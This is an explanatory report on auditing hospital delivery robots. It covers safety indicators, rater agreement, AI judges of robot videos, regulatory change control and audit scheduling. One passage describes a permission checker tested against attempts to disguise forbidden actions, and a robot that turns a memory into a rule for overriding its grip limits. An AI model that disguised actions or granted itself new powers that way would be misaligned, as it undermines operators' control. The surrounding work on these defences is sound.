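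A measurement that lacks a threshold or a claim is an ordinary performance measure. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. The three hesitations would normally belong in this category too, but they would become a safety matter if the safety case claimed that robots never delay an emergency team in a corridor.

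Some indicators make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one harmful contact per 20,000 robot-hours, a single contact by one robot doesn't disprove it. The auditor has to compare the fleet's total contacts with its total hours, and the number of contacts needed to disprove the claim depends on sampling error.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines how the method can fail. It distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has happened, from leading ones, which count warning signs such as unexpected emergency stops. UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The main difficulty is that an indicator can disprove a claim but can't prove it. The robots might stop within a metre of everyone they detect and still run into people they never detect. A large safety case also contains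 too many claims for engineers to attach an indicator to each. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose looking for accidents that no lower-level indicator warned about. The elderly visitor's fall would be one, if somebody reported it.

### Letting the worst behaviour set the score

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, extend their scheme to robots in service and score each ability by the robot's worst confirmed behaviour. They compare a robot that averages 0.85 but once collapsed to 0.20 with a robot that always scores 0.60. An average favours the first robot, but under their rule it would get 0.20, provided someone had confirmed the bad reading, and the steady one would get 0.60. The paper is a November 2026 preprint and reports no trials.

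The simplest way to apply this idea is a running minimum. If *x*ₜ is the latest reading and *m*ₜ is the score after it, then

*m*ₜ = min(*m*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The smaller of two numbers can't be larger than either of them, so *m*ₜ ≤ *m*ₜ₋₁. The score can therefore never rise, even after the manufacturer has fixed the fault.

False readings make this worse. If each of *n* independent readings has a probability *p* of being falsely low, the chance of at least one false reading is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as readings accumulate. Suppose the hospital's 200 robots each get one reading a day, and one reading in 10,000 is falsely low. After 30 days and 6,000 readings, the chance of at least one false reading in the fleet's record is about 45 per cent. After six months it is about 97 per cent.

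Eide and Holt quarantine a single very low reading, so it doesn't affect the score until another reading repeats it or an investigation rules out a measurement error. The investigation is important because, when clear video shows an injury, the score should change without waiting for a second one. Repetition, like averaging, helps with random errors but not with a badly calibrated sensor.

They also let the robot earn a new baseline by passing a fresh certification, after which the old minimum no longer limits its score. The original logs are not altered, and any confirmed failure that prompted the new certification becomes a compulsory test. For example, if robot 114 hit someone while reversing out of a lift, the repaired robot would have to show that it could reverse out of a lift safely.

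The rule still ignores how often something happens, so a robot that knocks into someone once in 60,000 hours gets the same score as one that does so every 60 hours. It also penalises frequent auditing, because the more readings an auditor takes, the lower the worst one is likely to be. A hospital that checks its robots daily could end up with a lower score than one that checks identical robots once a year. Auditors therefore need to report the worst behaviour with its frequency and the number of hours observed. It is also unclear how long a reading should stay in quarantine, and Eide and Holt ask people with operating data to help answer this.

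### Do the auditors agree?

Human marks are useful only if different auditors would give roughly the same ones. The spread on the specification sheet doesn't show whether they would. If two auditors each reject two of 20 segments, both report 0.90 and the spread is zero, even if they rejected none of the same segments.

*Cohen's kappa* is a common measure that compares two raters segment by segment and allows for agreement by chance. *Weighted kappa* also treats a disagreement between neighbouring levels as less serious than one between distant levels. In one standard form,

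κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*o*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ)

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the number of segments that one rater put at level *i* and the other at level *j*, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each level. The penalty *w*ᵢⱼ is zero when the raters agree. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two auditors, Ana and Ben, each rate 100 segments.

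| | Ben: safe | Ben: doubtful | Ben: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: safe | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| Ana: doubtful | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Ana: unsafe | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Ana and Ben agree on 82 of the 100 segments, differ by one level on 16 and differ by two levels on 2. With a penalty of 1 for a one-level disagreement and 2 for a two-level disagreement, the observed penalty is 16 + 4 = 20. Each of them calls 70 segments safe, 20 doubtful and 10 unsafe. By chance, Ana would say "safe" and Ben "doubtful" on 70 × 20/100 = 14 segments. Adding the other combinations brings the totals to 32 one-level disagreements and 14 two-level ones, for an expected penalty of 32 + 28 = 60. Kappa is 1 − 20/60, or about 0.67.

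ARC-2 requires the lower end of kappa's 95 per cent confidence interval to be at least 0.70 for ordinary abilities and 0.80 for those critical to safety or dignity. Ana and Ben agree 82 per cent of the time, but the lower end for these 100 segments is about 0.53, so they would fail both thresholds. The result also depends on the penalties for disagreement, which Eide and Holt don't specify. Penalties based on the squared distance between levels, which are also common, would raise Ana and Ben's kappa to 0.73.

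Weighted kappa works for only two raters. CRAB-H calls for at least three raters on safety-critical abilities and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that works for more than two.

Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all segments are safe, as they would be in the hospital. If two auditors each reject 10 of 1,000 segments but never the same one, they agree on 98 per cent of the segments, yet kappa is slightly below zero. If they had rejected five segments in common, kappa would be about 0.49. Because a few segments can change kappa so much, Eide and Holt require evaluators who suspect this problem to publish the full table of agreements. The hospital could also test its auditors on a set of recordings with many doubtful cases.

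When auditors can't agree well enough about an ability, ARC-2 has the operator replace the score with a safeguard. In a hypothetical example, evaluators reach a kappa of only 0.58 on whether a robot preserves a patient's dignity during a wheelchair transfer, so a person has to supervise that aspect of every transfer. The hospital could handle "robots must not frighten patients" in the same way, by sending a porter with each robot on the dementia ward. Auditors can also agree and still be wrong, since three people watching the same camera will all miss what happens behind a linen cage.

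### Can a model do the marking?

Researchers increasingly use *vision-language models*, which take in images and text, to judge recordings of robots. In most of the studies, the models judge whether the robot completed its task rather than whether it acted safely, but the results still show how well these models interpret what happens in a video.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. If 99.9 per cent of segments are safe, a judge that always answers "safe" is 99.9 per cent accurate. Studies therefore often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge gets right. A judge that guesses at random would be expected to score 50 per cent on this measure.

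*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 77 per cent, or roughly one wrong judgement in four. The models did well when success depended on an object visibly moving, but none exceeded 60 per cent on assembly tasks that depend on close physical contact. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from.

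Newer models do better on some robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared several in October 2026, including RoboJev-27B, a purpose-built judge. The table gives their balanced accuracy on the SO-101, a low-cost arm that appears in RoboJev-27B's training data, and on recordings from laboratories and robots that were not part of its robot-specific training.

| Judge | SO-101 arm | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots |
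|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The general models saw four images of each attempt and RoboJev at least ten, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But all three made far more errors on the unfamiliar recordings, and a hospital should expect the same until it has tested a judge on its own robots. In 65 of a further 200 videos, even the human labeller could not tell whether the robot had succeeded.

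Some models wrongly favour success when judging a robot's conduct, while others wrongly favour failure. Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards success. In one video, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In *OSCAR* (2026), however, a model that judged 100 real robot videos recognised 45 of the 50 failures and only 33 of the 50 successes. An auditor therefore needs to measure the errors of the particular model and set-up before correcting for them.

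Asking several models instead of one helps only slightly. A majority vote of the three best models in FailBench scored 78 per cent, against 76 for the best alone. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) compared three models that rated robot videos, and even the pair it chose for their higher agreement had only a moderate Cohen's kappa. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised the best FailBench model's score by about 2 percentage points.

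Judging safety from images also depends on how often they are taken. Four images spread evenly over a 10-minute delivery would be 200 seconds apart, and a collision could easily happen between them. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models notice unsafe actions in homes, found that low image rates missed brief hazards, very high rates added noise, and five images a second worked best. At that rate, a 10-minute delivery would produce 3,000 images. Chen also warns that RoboJev may miss brief contacts and is not a safety monitor.

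Explicit rules can do better when the right measurements exist. Luo and colleagues' automatic checks caught 98.8 per cent of the runs that human reviewers called unsafe, and 95.8 per cent of their alarms were correct. But the checks had exact data from the simulator on where every object was and which objects were touching. A hospital has no such data on its patients, although it can apply rules to a robot's speed, position and bumper readings. A model might then look for what those sensors miss. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that models could give useful warnings before unsafe events in three case studies, but the best set-up depended on the safety objective, and the handling of rare unsafe situations still needs work.

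The events the hospital cares about are rare. Suppose a model flags 78 per cent of unsafe segments and 22 per cent of safe ones, similar to the results on unfamiliar robots, and that seven of the 7,200 segments in the monthly sample are unsafe. The model would flag five or six of the unsafe segments, along with nearly 1,600 safe ones. If the hospital used the model's marks directly, the fleet would score about 0.78, when the true share of safe segments was 0.999. The hospital could correct the score if it knew the error rates, but a mistake of one percentage point in the estimated false-alarm rate would shift the corrected score by nearly two points, many times the true share of unsafe segments.

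The model would be more useful for choosing which segments people should watch. An auditor could review the segments it flags in about 13 hours instead of 60. The auditor should also watch a random sample of the segments the model passed, because a model that misses one kind of accident will probably keep missing it.

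## Which changes make an earlier audit invalid?

By June, the hospital needs to know how much of January's audit it can still use. It can't repeat the whole audit after every change, because in a fleet of 200 robots somebody replaces a part or alters a setting almost every day. But a change casts doubt only on the findings that depended on what changed. New tyres, for example, may lengthen the stopping distance, but they don't affect how quickly the manufacturer answers complaints.

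### From new software to a new ward

| Change | Example from the fleet | Findings now in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | An update replaces the model that recognises people | Any test in which a robot had to notice someone |
| New settings or prompts (written instructions to a model) | A technician raises the speed limit, or the manufacturer tells the route-planning model to avoid delays | Stopping distances, and how often robots give way |
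| Learning on the job | Robot 114 learns that people outside the canteen usually step aside, and starts braking later | Passing distances for that robot |
| Added skills | The robots learn to push swing doors open | Contact forces, and the risk to anyone behind a door |
| A model replaced by its supplier | The manufacturer rents a speech model, and the new version no longer recognises "wait" in a strong accent | Anything that relied on spoken commands |
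| Worn or swapped hardware | A replacement bumper is stiffer than the original | The force of a collision |
| A changed site with the same software | The hospital sends the robots to the children's ward | Results from tests that used only adults |

People easily overlook a changed setting because the software version stays the same. With the same braking force, braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so raising the speed limit from 0.8 to 1.0 metres a second increases the distance by about 56 per cent. Engineers use the term *configuration drift* when settings gradually move away from those an auditor examined. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it among the fast-changing features that software should monitor continuously. It also proposes that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. The January report might say that its stopping distances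 hold only while the speed limit is 0.8 metres a second or less. If a technician then raised the limit on the third floor to clear a backlog, the result would lapse for those robots but not for the others. A finding cannot lapse this way if it depends on an assumption that nobody identified during the audit.

Learning on the job also makes the robots differ from one another. After an ordinary update, all 200 run the same software, so the auditor can test a few. If each robot then learns from its own ward, a test of robot 114 gradually becomes weaker evidence about robot 115.

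The hospital has least control over the suppliers' models, and the literature may have neglected them. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements from 74 publications on whether AI systems keep working acceptably when conditions change. The 128 practitioners they then consulted supported the list but said it lacked a requirement covering external components and suppliers. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, note that companies increasingly run robot models on their own servers and replace them on their own schedules, but say they know of no documented robotics incident caused by this. If a supplier doesn't announce a replacement, the auditor has to detect it from outside.

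### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

An auditor who repeats a test and gets a very different result may still not know what has changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, a language model behind the chatbot ChatGPT, by asking both whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the share of correct answers fell from 97.6 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

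All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. For Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability, since both versions were mostly guessing.

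Chen and colleagues revised the paper to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, and the June version labelled 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite. This seems to contradict the reply, because a March version that always answered "prime" would have scored only 50 per cent. The choice of composites probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are divisible by 2 or 5. The March version apparently identified many of these easy composites. It also followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters, compared with about four for the June version. Nobody showed whether a differently worded question would have restored the earlier performance.

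An auditor of robots can repeat the original test's mistake by including only runs in which the robot should stop. Suppose a dummy steps out on every run down the test corridor. A robot that stops for everything, including shadows, would get a perfect score. If the manufacturer then made it less hesitant, its score would fall, even if it could still tell people from shadows as well as before. The auditor therefore also needs some runs in which the robot should keep going.

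Knowing whether an ability is still there helps with the repair, since adjusting a threshold is much easier than retraining a model. But the earlier audit is still invalid, because the robot can hit a patient with its current settings even if it would have behaved safely with others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point for software, where a change in behaviour can break a product built on a model even if the model still has the ability.

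### When a changed robot counts as a new one

The European Union's AI Act has a legal test for when a change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026), a change after release is a *substantial modification* if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system, which needs a new assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation has a related test, based on whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.

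The legal test raises an old philosophical problem about when a changed object is still the same object. Ferrario argues that an AI system stays the same between two dates if its function, the qualities people require of it, and its level of each quality are unchanged. In Ferrario's example, a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients get priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds constraints to make it fairer to older patients, and adds a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's test, the clinicians are right unless the original documents provided for the changes, because the new constraints and explanations altered the required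 qualities.

Now suppose that the delivery robots' June update contains a new model for detecting people. The robots are required to detect anyone at three metres, and in January they just managed this for everyone. After the update, they detect people who are standing at 3.3 metres but people in wheelchairs at only 2.8. The robots' function and requirements haven't changed, so only the level is in question. If nine in ten people in the corridors are standing, the average detection distance has risen from 3.0 to 3.25 metres, and the manufacturer can say that the robots have improved, but an auditor who looks at wheelchair users separately will find that the robots no longer comply.

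Ferrario's test doesn't settle this, because it combines all the qualities into one overall level without fixing how much each should count. The hospital would face the same problem as with a composite safety score. Taken literally, the test would also class a robot that had only improved as a new system, because its level had changed. To avoid this, Ferrario proposes specifying acceptable changes in advance. The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't offer a validated procedure for compliance.

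The legal test leaves room for other disputes too:

- **How broad the purpose is.** Under the Act, the intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes. If the manufacturer wrote "deliveries on adult wards", the children's ward is a new purpose. If it wrote "deliveries in hospitals", it can argue that nothing has changed. This rewards vague descriptions, and Ferrario recommends making them precise enough to test.
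- **How much evidence of a problem the test needs.** The definition covers a change that *affects* compliance, while a recital, which is part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to one that *may* affect it and gives a new operating system as an example. If the manufacturer replaced the robots' operating system, it could point to the definition and say that every test still passes. The auditor could point to the recital.
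- **How to count small changes.** Suppose each of 12 monthly updates lengthens the stopping distance by one centimetre, and the manufacturer tolerates two. Every update passes when engineers compare it with the previous version, but after a year the robots need 12 centimetres more. The auditor has to compare each version with the certified baseline.

Ferrario also points out that the Act has no explicit rule for deciding whether two systems are the same at a given moment. This matters when applying evidence about one robot to another. If robot 114 fails to see a wheelchair, the hospital needs to know whether to withdraw the other 199, and a second hospital using the same model with different settings needs to know whether to act. Ferrario proposes comparing the two systems' functions, required qualities and levels. A good inventory of settings and parts would make that comparison much quicker.

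### Changes approved in advance

The manufacturer can avoid many of these arguments by agreeing on changes before making them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices through a *predetermined change control plan*, which the manufacturer submits with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

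A plan has three parts, which the FDA had already described in its 2024 version of the guidance. The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also states how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether they will apply to every device or vary from site to site. The modification protocol specifies the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will learn about an update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. In its January 2025 webinar on the guidance, the FDA added that this assessment should cover the changes both individually and together, which would help to catch the 12 extra centimetres.

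The webinar gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that processes images 20 per cent faster with statistically equivalent performance needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan doesn't mention doses.

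A lunch-delivery robot is probably not a medical device, but its manufacturer could write a similar plan for the hospital. The plan might allow monthly retraining of the detection model, provided that each version detects standing adults, wheelchair users and people on crutches at three metres in fixed corridor tests. The June update would then fail the wheelchair test. Nobody would need to debate whether a better average makes up for this, because the manufacturer would have accepted a separate pass mark for each group before it knew the results.

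The manufacturer still needs a new application for most significant changes that the plan doesn't list. It will probably also need one if it makes a listed change but skips a step in the protocol or misses a pass mark. A plan can't take a device beyond its intended use, and rewriting the plan generally requires a new application. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August version of the guidance also explains when a change still triggers a new submission. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far it may change.

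The trade publication Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA had authorised these plans through all three of its main routes to market. But the FDA doesn't review each update made under a plan before release. The manufacturer decides for itself whether it has followed the protocol and keeps the evidence. An auditor could pick one update and check that the tests came before the release, used the agreed data and met the original pass marks.

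For road vehicles, *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets the approval requirements for software updates. A manufacturer needs a *software update management system*, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates, before it can get a vehicle type approved. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension to it. This applies to updates made in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

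The manufacturer also gives each relevant set of software an identifier, called an RXSWIN. In an example from the safety company UL Solutions, the identifier for steering software starts with "RX79", because UN Regulation 79 covers steering, and continues with a number for the software version. If an update fails or stops halfway, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state.

An FDA plan authorises particular changes, whereas Regulation 156 mainly concerns the manufacturer's procedure for handling changes. The manufacturer doesn't need to extend the approval for a music player update that doesn't affect any approved system. The regulation also doesn't cover worn tyres, or a car that starts driving somewhere unfamiliar with the same software. The identifier records only which software a vehicle has, not how that software behaves. The hospital could still copy the method by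 giving separate identifiers to the software for braking, detecting people and opening doors. An auditor would then see at once which January results an update might have affected.

Requirements can change, as robots do. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) records a proposal that certificates for update management systems should state which series of amendments to Regulation 156 they follow, because newer requirements may force manufacturers to change their systems. An audit report similarly needs to name the edition of each standard the auditor used. If the hospital lowers the permitted contact force in May, the January measurements may still be accurate, but someone has to compare them with the new limit.

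### Distance from an approved region

Legal tests give a yes or no answer, but a robot can also be slightly outside its approved limits or a long way outside them. In ARC-2, Eide and Holt propose measuring this as a distance. They treat the certified baseline as a region *B*, which contains every state the certifier has approved. If *S*(*t*) is the robot's state at time *t*, then

Δ(*t*) = inf ‖*S*(*t*) − *b*‖, over all *b* in *B*

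A robot's compliance can be judged by the distance from its present state to the nearest approved one. Suppose the approved region contains every robot that detects people at three metres or more and stops within one metre. A robot that detects people at 3.4 metres and stops in 0.8 is inside the region, so its distance is zero. For a robot that detects people at 2.8 metres and stops in 1.1, the nearest approved state is 3.0 and 1.0, so its distance is √(0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.22 metres. A robot complies if its distance is zero or within an authorised tolerance.

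Using a region allows for harmless variation, such as slightly different brakes on each robot. It also accounts for gradual change, because the auditor always measures from the approved region, not from last month's version, so twelve small changes in the same direction are measured as their total.

The calculation was easy because both quantities were in metres. If the auditor also wanted to include late deliveries, someone would have to decide how many minutes of delay should count the same as 0.1 metres. Eide and Holt don't specify this, or how to treat missing data or combine readings over time.

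They also concede that nobody can observe the distance directly. An auditor would have to use proxies, such as software versions, hard stops per hour and the share of deliveries completed. These can stay normal when something important has changed. If only one person in ten uses a wheelchair, the number of hard stops may barely move after the June update, even though wheelchair users are now at greater risk. Eide and Holt therefore want each authorisation to specify the proxies, how often to measure them, and which readings should lead to a full evaluation. The software of a robot that keeps learning would never match a fixed version, so they suggest checking whether the robot stays within a range of changes approved beforehand, much as in an FDA plan.

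Eide and Holt separate changes in the model, its tested abilities and its performance at work from changes in the surroundings. If the robot has become worse, the operator might restrict what it may do. If the surroundings have changed, Eide and Holt call for a new certification or a revision of the approved operating conditions. A robot moved to the children's ward with unchanged software, for example, may recognise adults as well as it did in January. Lowering its score would send engineers looking for a fault that doesn't exist. But the January tests did not cover toddlers who run after a robot and grab its tray, so someone has to test the robots with child-sized dummies and write a new baseline for the ward.

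The robots shouldn't carry on working there in the meantime, though. Eide and Holt treat a sudden move into an unauthorised area as a safety event that needs an immediate response. They allow a slower response to gradual change, such as an adult ward that slowly admits more frail patients, which they propose to detect by comparing sensor data from the site with data from the original certification. If 2 per cent of the people the robots met in January had walking frames and 15 per cent do in June, the baseline needs a review. Sensor data would probably not show that half the porters are new, however, so the auditor would still need the staff rosters.

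A changed site can also make a robot look better. If the hospital moves its outpatient clinic to another building, the corridors empty and harmful contacts fall. Eide and Holt warn that better results may reflect easier tasks, and would require a person to confirm the improvement before giving the robot more freedom. They don't propose values for the thresholds that would trigger any of these responses.

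### Fixed permissions, changing skills

Qin and colleagues expect robots to learn constantly, so they define a robot by what it has permission to do rather than by its software or performance. Before a robot starts work, its operator writes a contract stating its purpose, its powers and prohibitions, its skills, the format of its stored memories, the bodies it may control, who may update it, and how people will audit it. A cryptographic fingerprint of this contract serves as the robot's identity, which stays the same however much the robot learns.

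Before the robot carries out an action, a separate program works out what effect it would have and blocks it if that effect falls outside the contract. The robot can freely learn new skills whose effects stay within the contract, and the system logs them. To widen the contract, the operator has to sign the change with a digital key, which also changes the fingerprint. A new body or model supplier also needs a signature.

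For example, a delivery robot could learn a quicker route through corridors it already has permission to use. But if it learned to push doors open, and its contract didn't allow it to apply force to doors, the checker would stop it until the hospital signed its approval. A robot's memories can cause the same problem. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot learns to grip lower because a glass shelf flexes, which is harmless. But if it generalized this into a rule to override its grip limits whenever it was uncertain, it would have given itself new powers.

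Qin and colleagues tried to teach three small language models a robot's limits. The training made the models more cautious in general but did not reliably teach them the operator's specific rule. They did little or no better than models trained on a shuffled version of the rule with no usable content.

The proposal therefore depends on the checker classifying effects correctly. Qin and colleagues tested several checkers against 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A checker that looked only at the action's name let 75 per cent through. Two that examined the command's text and the file locations in it let 50 and 25 per cent through, and one that traced what the action actually touched stopped all 32. This is a good result for a small test, but it was run entirely in software. Even if the 32 attempts had been a random sample of possible attacks, stopping all of them would be compatible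 with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent.

Physical effects are harder to classify than changes to files, which a program can trace. Driving forward 40 centimetres is routine in an empty corridor but would injure a child sitting behind the linen cage. The checker has to detect the child, and it may be relying on the same cameras that failed to show her to the robot. If each robot makes ten decisions a second, the fleet makes about 2.16 billion a month. A checker that misclassified one in a million would make about 2,160 mistakes a month, although most would probably do no harm.

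Qin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the checker is sound. Building a sound checker for a robot with an unlimited range of actions is an unsolved problem, and a fully general solution is impossible because no program can work out the effect of every other program. They suggest restricting the robot to a fixed set of action types whose effects a checker can follow. That would suit a delivery robot better than a household robot that someone might ask to do anything.

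Even a perfect checker would not show whether January's safety results still hold. After the June update, the robots detect wheelchairs later, but they have no new powers and drive through the same corridors at the same speed. Under this scheme, an ordinary update like this from the existing supplier could go ahead without a signature. The hospital would need the contract to control what the robots may do, and something like a change plan or ARC-2's distance to find out whether they still do it safely.

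The contract can also be wrong from the start. It may be so loose that the robot never needs a signature, or so tight that a ward manager has to approve 40 requests a day and soon stops reading them. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter form of approval for routine requests within limits the operator has already agreed to, but they don't know how often people can sign before approval becomes a formality.

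## When should audits take place, and what should follow a bad result?

The hospital can audit its robots on a schedule, for example every January, or after an event such as a software update or an injury. It can also have software check the robots constantly. It will probably need all three, because the things an auditor examines change at very different speeds.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the frequency of an audit should match how fast its subject changes. AI companies would have a deep assessment of governance and safety culture once or twice a year, a review after each release or serious incident, and constant automated checks of settings and behaviour. The hospital might examine the manufacturer's complaint handling every year, run corridor tests after each monthly update, and compare the robots' settings with the certified baseline every night. Under the proposal, frequency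 should also depend on risk. An emergency stop button hardly ever changes, but it needs frequent tests because a yearly one could leave a failure undetected for most of a year.

*R-BED* divides the work into four activities and states what each can establish.

| Activity | What it establishes | Example from the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | Whether the evidence and the approval are still current | Are the January braking tests still within their review date? |
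| Continuous monitoring | Whether a measurement has crossed a preset limit | Did any robot exceed its speed limit today? |
| Scheduled challenge | Whether safeguards and monitors still work | Does the log record a contact when someone pushes a bumper? |
| Reassessment after an event | Whether particular evidence still holds | Do the detection tests survive the June update? |

Hospitals could easily neglect the scheduled challenge. A month without recorded contacts is reassuring only if someone has recently pushed a few bumpers.

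For the most serious risks, *R-BED* suggests automatic checks every day, a human review every week, a retest of safeguards every month, and an approval that lasts at most 90 days. For the least serious, the automatic checks are monthly, human reviews and safeguard retests are annual, and the approval can last a year. The paper calls these intervals illustrative defaults and has no data to support them. If the auditors can't do everything, the most serious risks come first, but some of the budget goes to random audits so that nothing goes unchecked indefinitely.

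More frequent audits also take more of people's time. *R-BED* doesn't establish how much work its records would create. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that organisations rarely document audits more than once a year, even in high-risk industries, because a formal audit often takes auditors and the people they examine several weeks of work. The hospital therefore needs some idea of what it would gain from auditing more often.

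### The cost of waiting

Suppose audits take place *T* days apart and a fault is equally likely to appear at any time between them. The next audit is then *T*/2 days away on average. If each audit has a probability *p* of finding the fault, it takes 1/*p* audits on average, so the fault survives for another 1/*p* − 1 intervals after the first audit. The mean delay is

*D* = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

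Suppose the fault doubles the fleet's rate of harmful contacts, adding one per 20,000 robot-hours. The fleet works 2,000 robot-hours a day, so each day of delay adds 0.1 harmful contacts on average.

| Days between audits | Chance that an audit finds the fault | Mean delay in days | Robot-hours with the fault | Extra harmful contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 45 | 90,000 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 15 | 30,000 | 1.5 |
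| 30 | 0.5 | 45 | 90,000 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 3.5 | 7,000 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 21,000 | 1.05 |

Monthly audits that each miss half of all faults find a fault no sooner, on average, than quarterly audits that miss none. How many faults an audit misses depends largely on how much operating data the auditor has.

The formula assumes that faults appear at random times, which is reasonable for worn wheels but not for software. Suppose two hospitals both audit monthly, and a fault arrives with a monthly update. The hospital that audits the day after the update finds the fault almost immediately, while the one that audits just before the next update leaves it in place for about 29 days.

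It also assumes that every audit has the same chance of finding the fault, regardless of earlier results, but some faults are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are obvious, with *p* = 1, and the other half are obscure, with *p* = 0.1. With monthly audits, the obvious ones last 15 days on average and the obscure ones 285, for an overall mean of 150. Putting the average *p* of 0.55 into the formula would give only about 40 days. And if an audit cannot detect a fault, such as a collision that the sensors never register, running the audit every day won't help.

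The formula assumes that someone fixes the fault as soon as the auditor finds it. If the manufacturer takes 14 days to fix it and the robots keep working in the meantime, moving from weekly to daily audits cuts the average time a fault lasts from 17.5 days to 14.5. Eide and Holt therefore want each robot's authorisation to set a maximum response time.

### Why surprise matters

The people who look after the robots may prepare for an audit if they know when it is due. Suppose a contractor has to clean the robots' sensors every night. If the auditor always comes on the first Monday of the month, the contractor can clean them thoroughly the day before and skip some of the other nights.

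*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) models the simplest version of this problem as a game in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the contractor's payoff comes first and the auditor's second.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor skips the cleaning | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Contractor cleans | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The auditor and the contractor should both choose at random, because no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always checks, the contractor always cleans, and the checks are a waste of time. But once the auditor stops checking, the contractor does better by skipping the cleaning.

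If the auditor checks with probability *q*, skipping earns the contractor an average of −*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − 3*q*, which falls to zero at *q* = 2/3. So if the auditor commits to checking slightly more than two thirds of nights, without revealing which, the contractor does best to clean every night. If the contractor knew the dates, it would still gain by skipping the unchecked nights. The auditor can check less often if the penalty is larger. With a penalty of 18 instead of 1, checking just over one night in 10 would be enough.

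Evidence from other fields suggests that people do respond in this way. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi studied US nursing homes, where inspections are typically unannounced but often predictable in their timing. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and patient survival followed the same pattern. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on enforcing a ban on selling hake. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often when visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other schedule, because frequent visits gave them more chances to learn the timetable. For the hospital, shortening *T* can therefore also lower *p*.

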